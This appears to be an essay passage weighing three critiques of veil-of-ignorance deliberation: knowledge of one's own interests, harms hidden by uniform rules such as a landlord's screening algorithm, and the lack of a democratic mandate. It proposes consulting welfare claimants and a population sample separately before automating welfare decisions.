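One of the three main arguments critics make against hiding people's position is that people know their own interests best. This argument is most convincing when applied to their present lives. A claimant knows what a delayed payment does to the household, but a claims handler doesn't know what job they will have in ten years. Organisers can also use people's knowledge without letting their position decide the outcome. For example, claimants could explain how a wrongful refusal affects them, and then everyone could choose a rule as though they had an equal chance of being anyone in the country.

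Critics also argue that hiding people's social position can obscure injustice. Suppose a landlord's algorithm rejects applicants with employment gaps. It applies the same rule to everyone, but it rejects many people who stopped work to care for a relative. Defenders of the veil can reply that people behind it can still see what happens to each person, even though they don't know which person they will be. In the harvesting game, for example, participants could see how each rule would affect every field. But people behind the veil can only object to harms included in the description they are given. If nobody who has cared for a relative helps write that description, an employment gap may look like a sign of unreliability.

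The third argument is that preferences nobody voted on carry no mandate. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a population has no single will that the right method could uncover. Every method rests on assumptions, such as who counts as representative and which options people can choose from. They describe the result of a deliberative poll as a hypothetical will, because it shows what people would think if they were better informed. They want such results to guide decisions but not bind anyone. The same applies even more strongly to a choice made behind a veil of ignorance, since everyone in the real world has a social position.

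Supporters of the veil can accept this. A choice made behind it can provide reasons for a policy, and an elected legislature can then supply the mandate. Colorado's working group had no mandate either until the legislature voted on its proposal. But politicians can ignore advice they dislike. Weinberg notes that official responses to public recommendations are often opaque or absent, and Lukensmeyer, in *Democracy in Practice*, calls accountability essential but hard to secure. A law requiring officials to answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons, would make recommendations harder to ignore while leaving the decision with elected representatives.

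Much of the dispute is about which question to ask people. What a system would do to them depends on their social position, so hiding that position loses information. But their position can mislead them when they are asked which rule should apply to everyone. A government planning to automate welfare decisions could ask claimants how the system would affect them and publish their answers separately, then ask a sample of the whole population to read those answers and choose a rule. Claimants might still object to the rule the sample chose, and the legislature would have to decide whether their objection should prevail.
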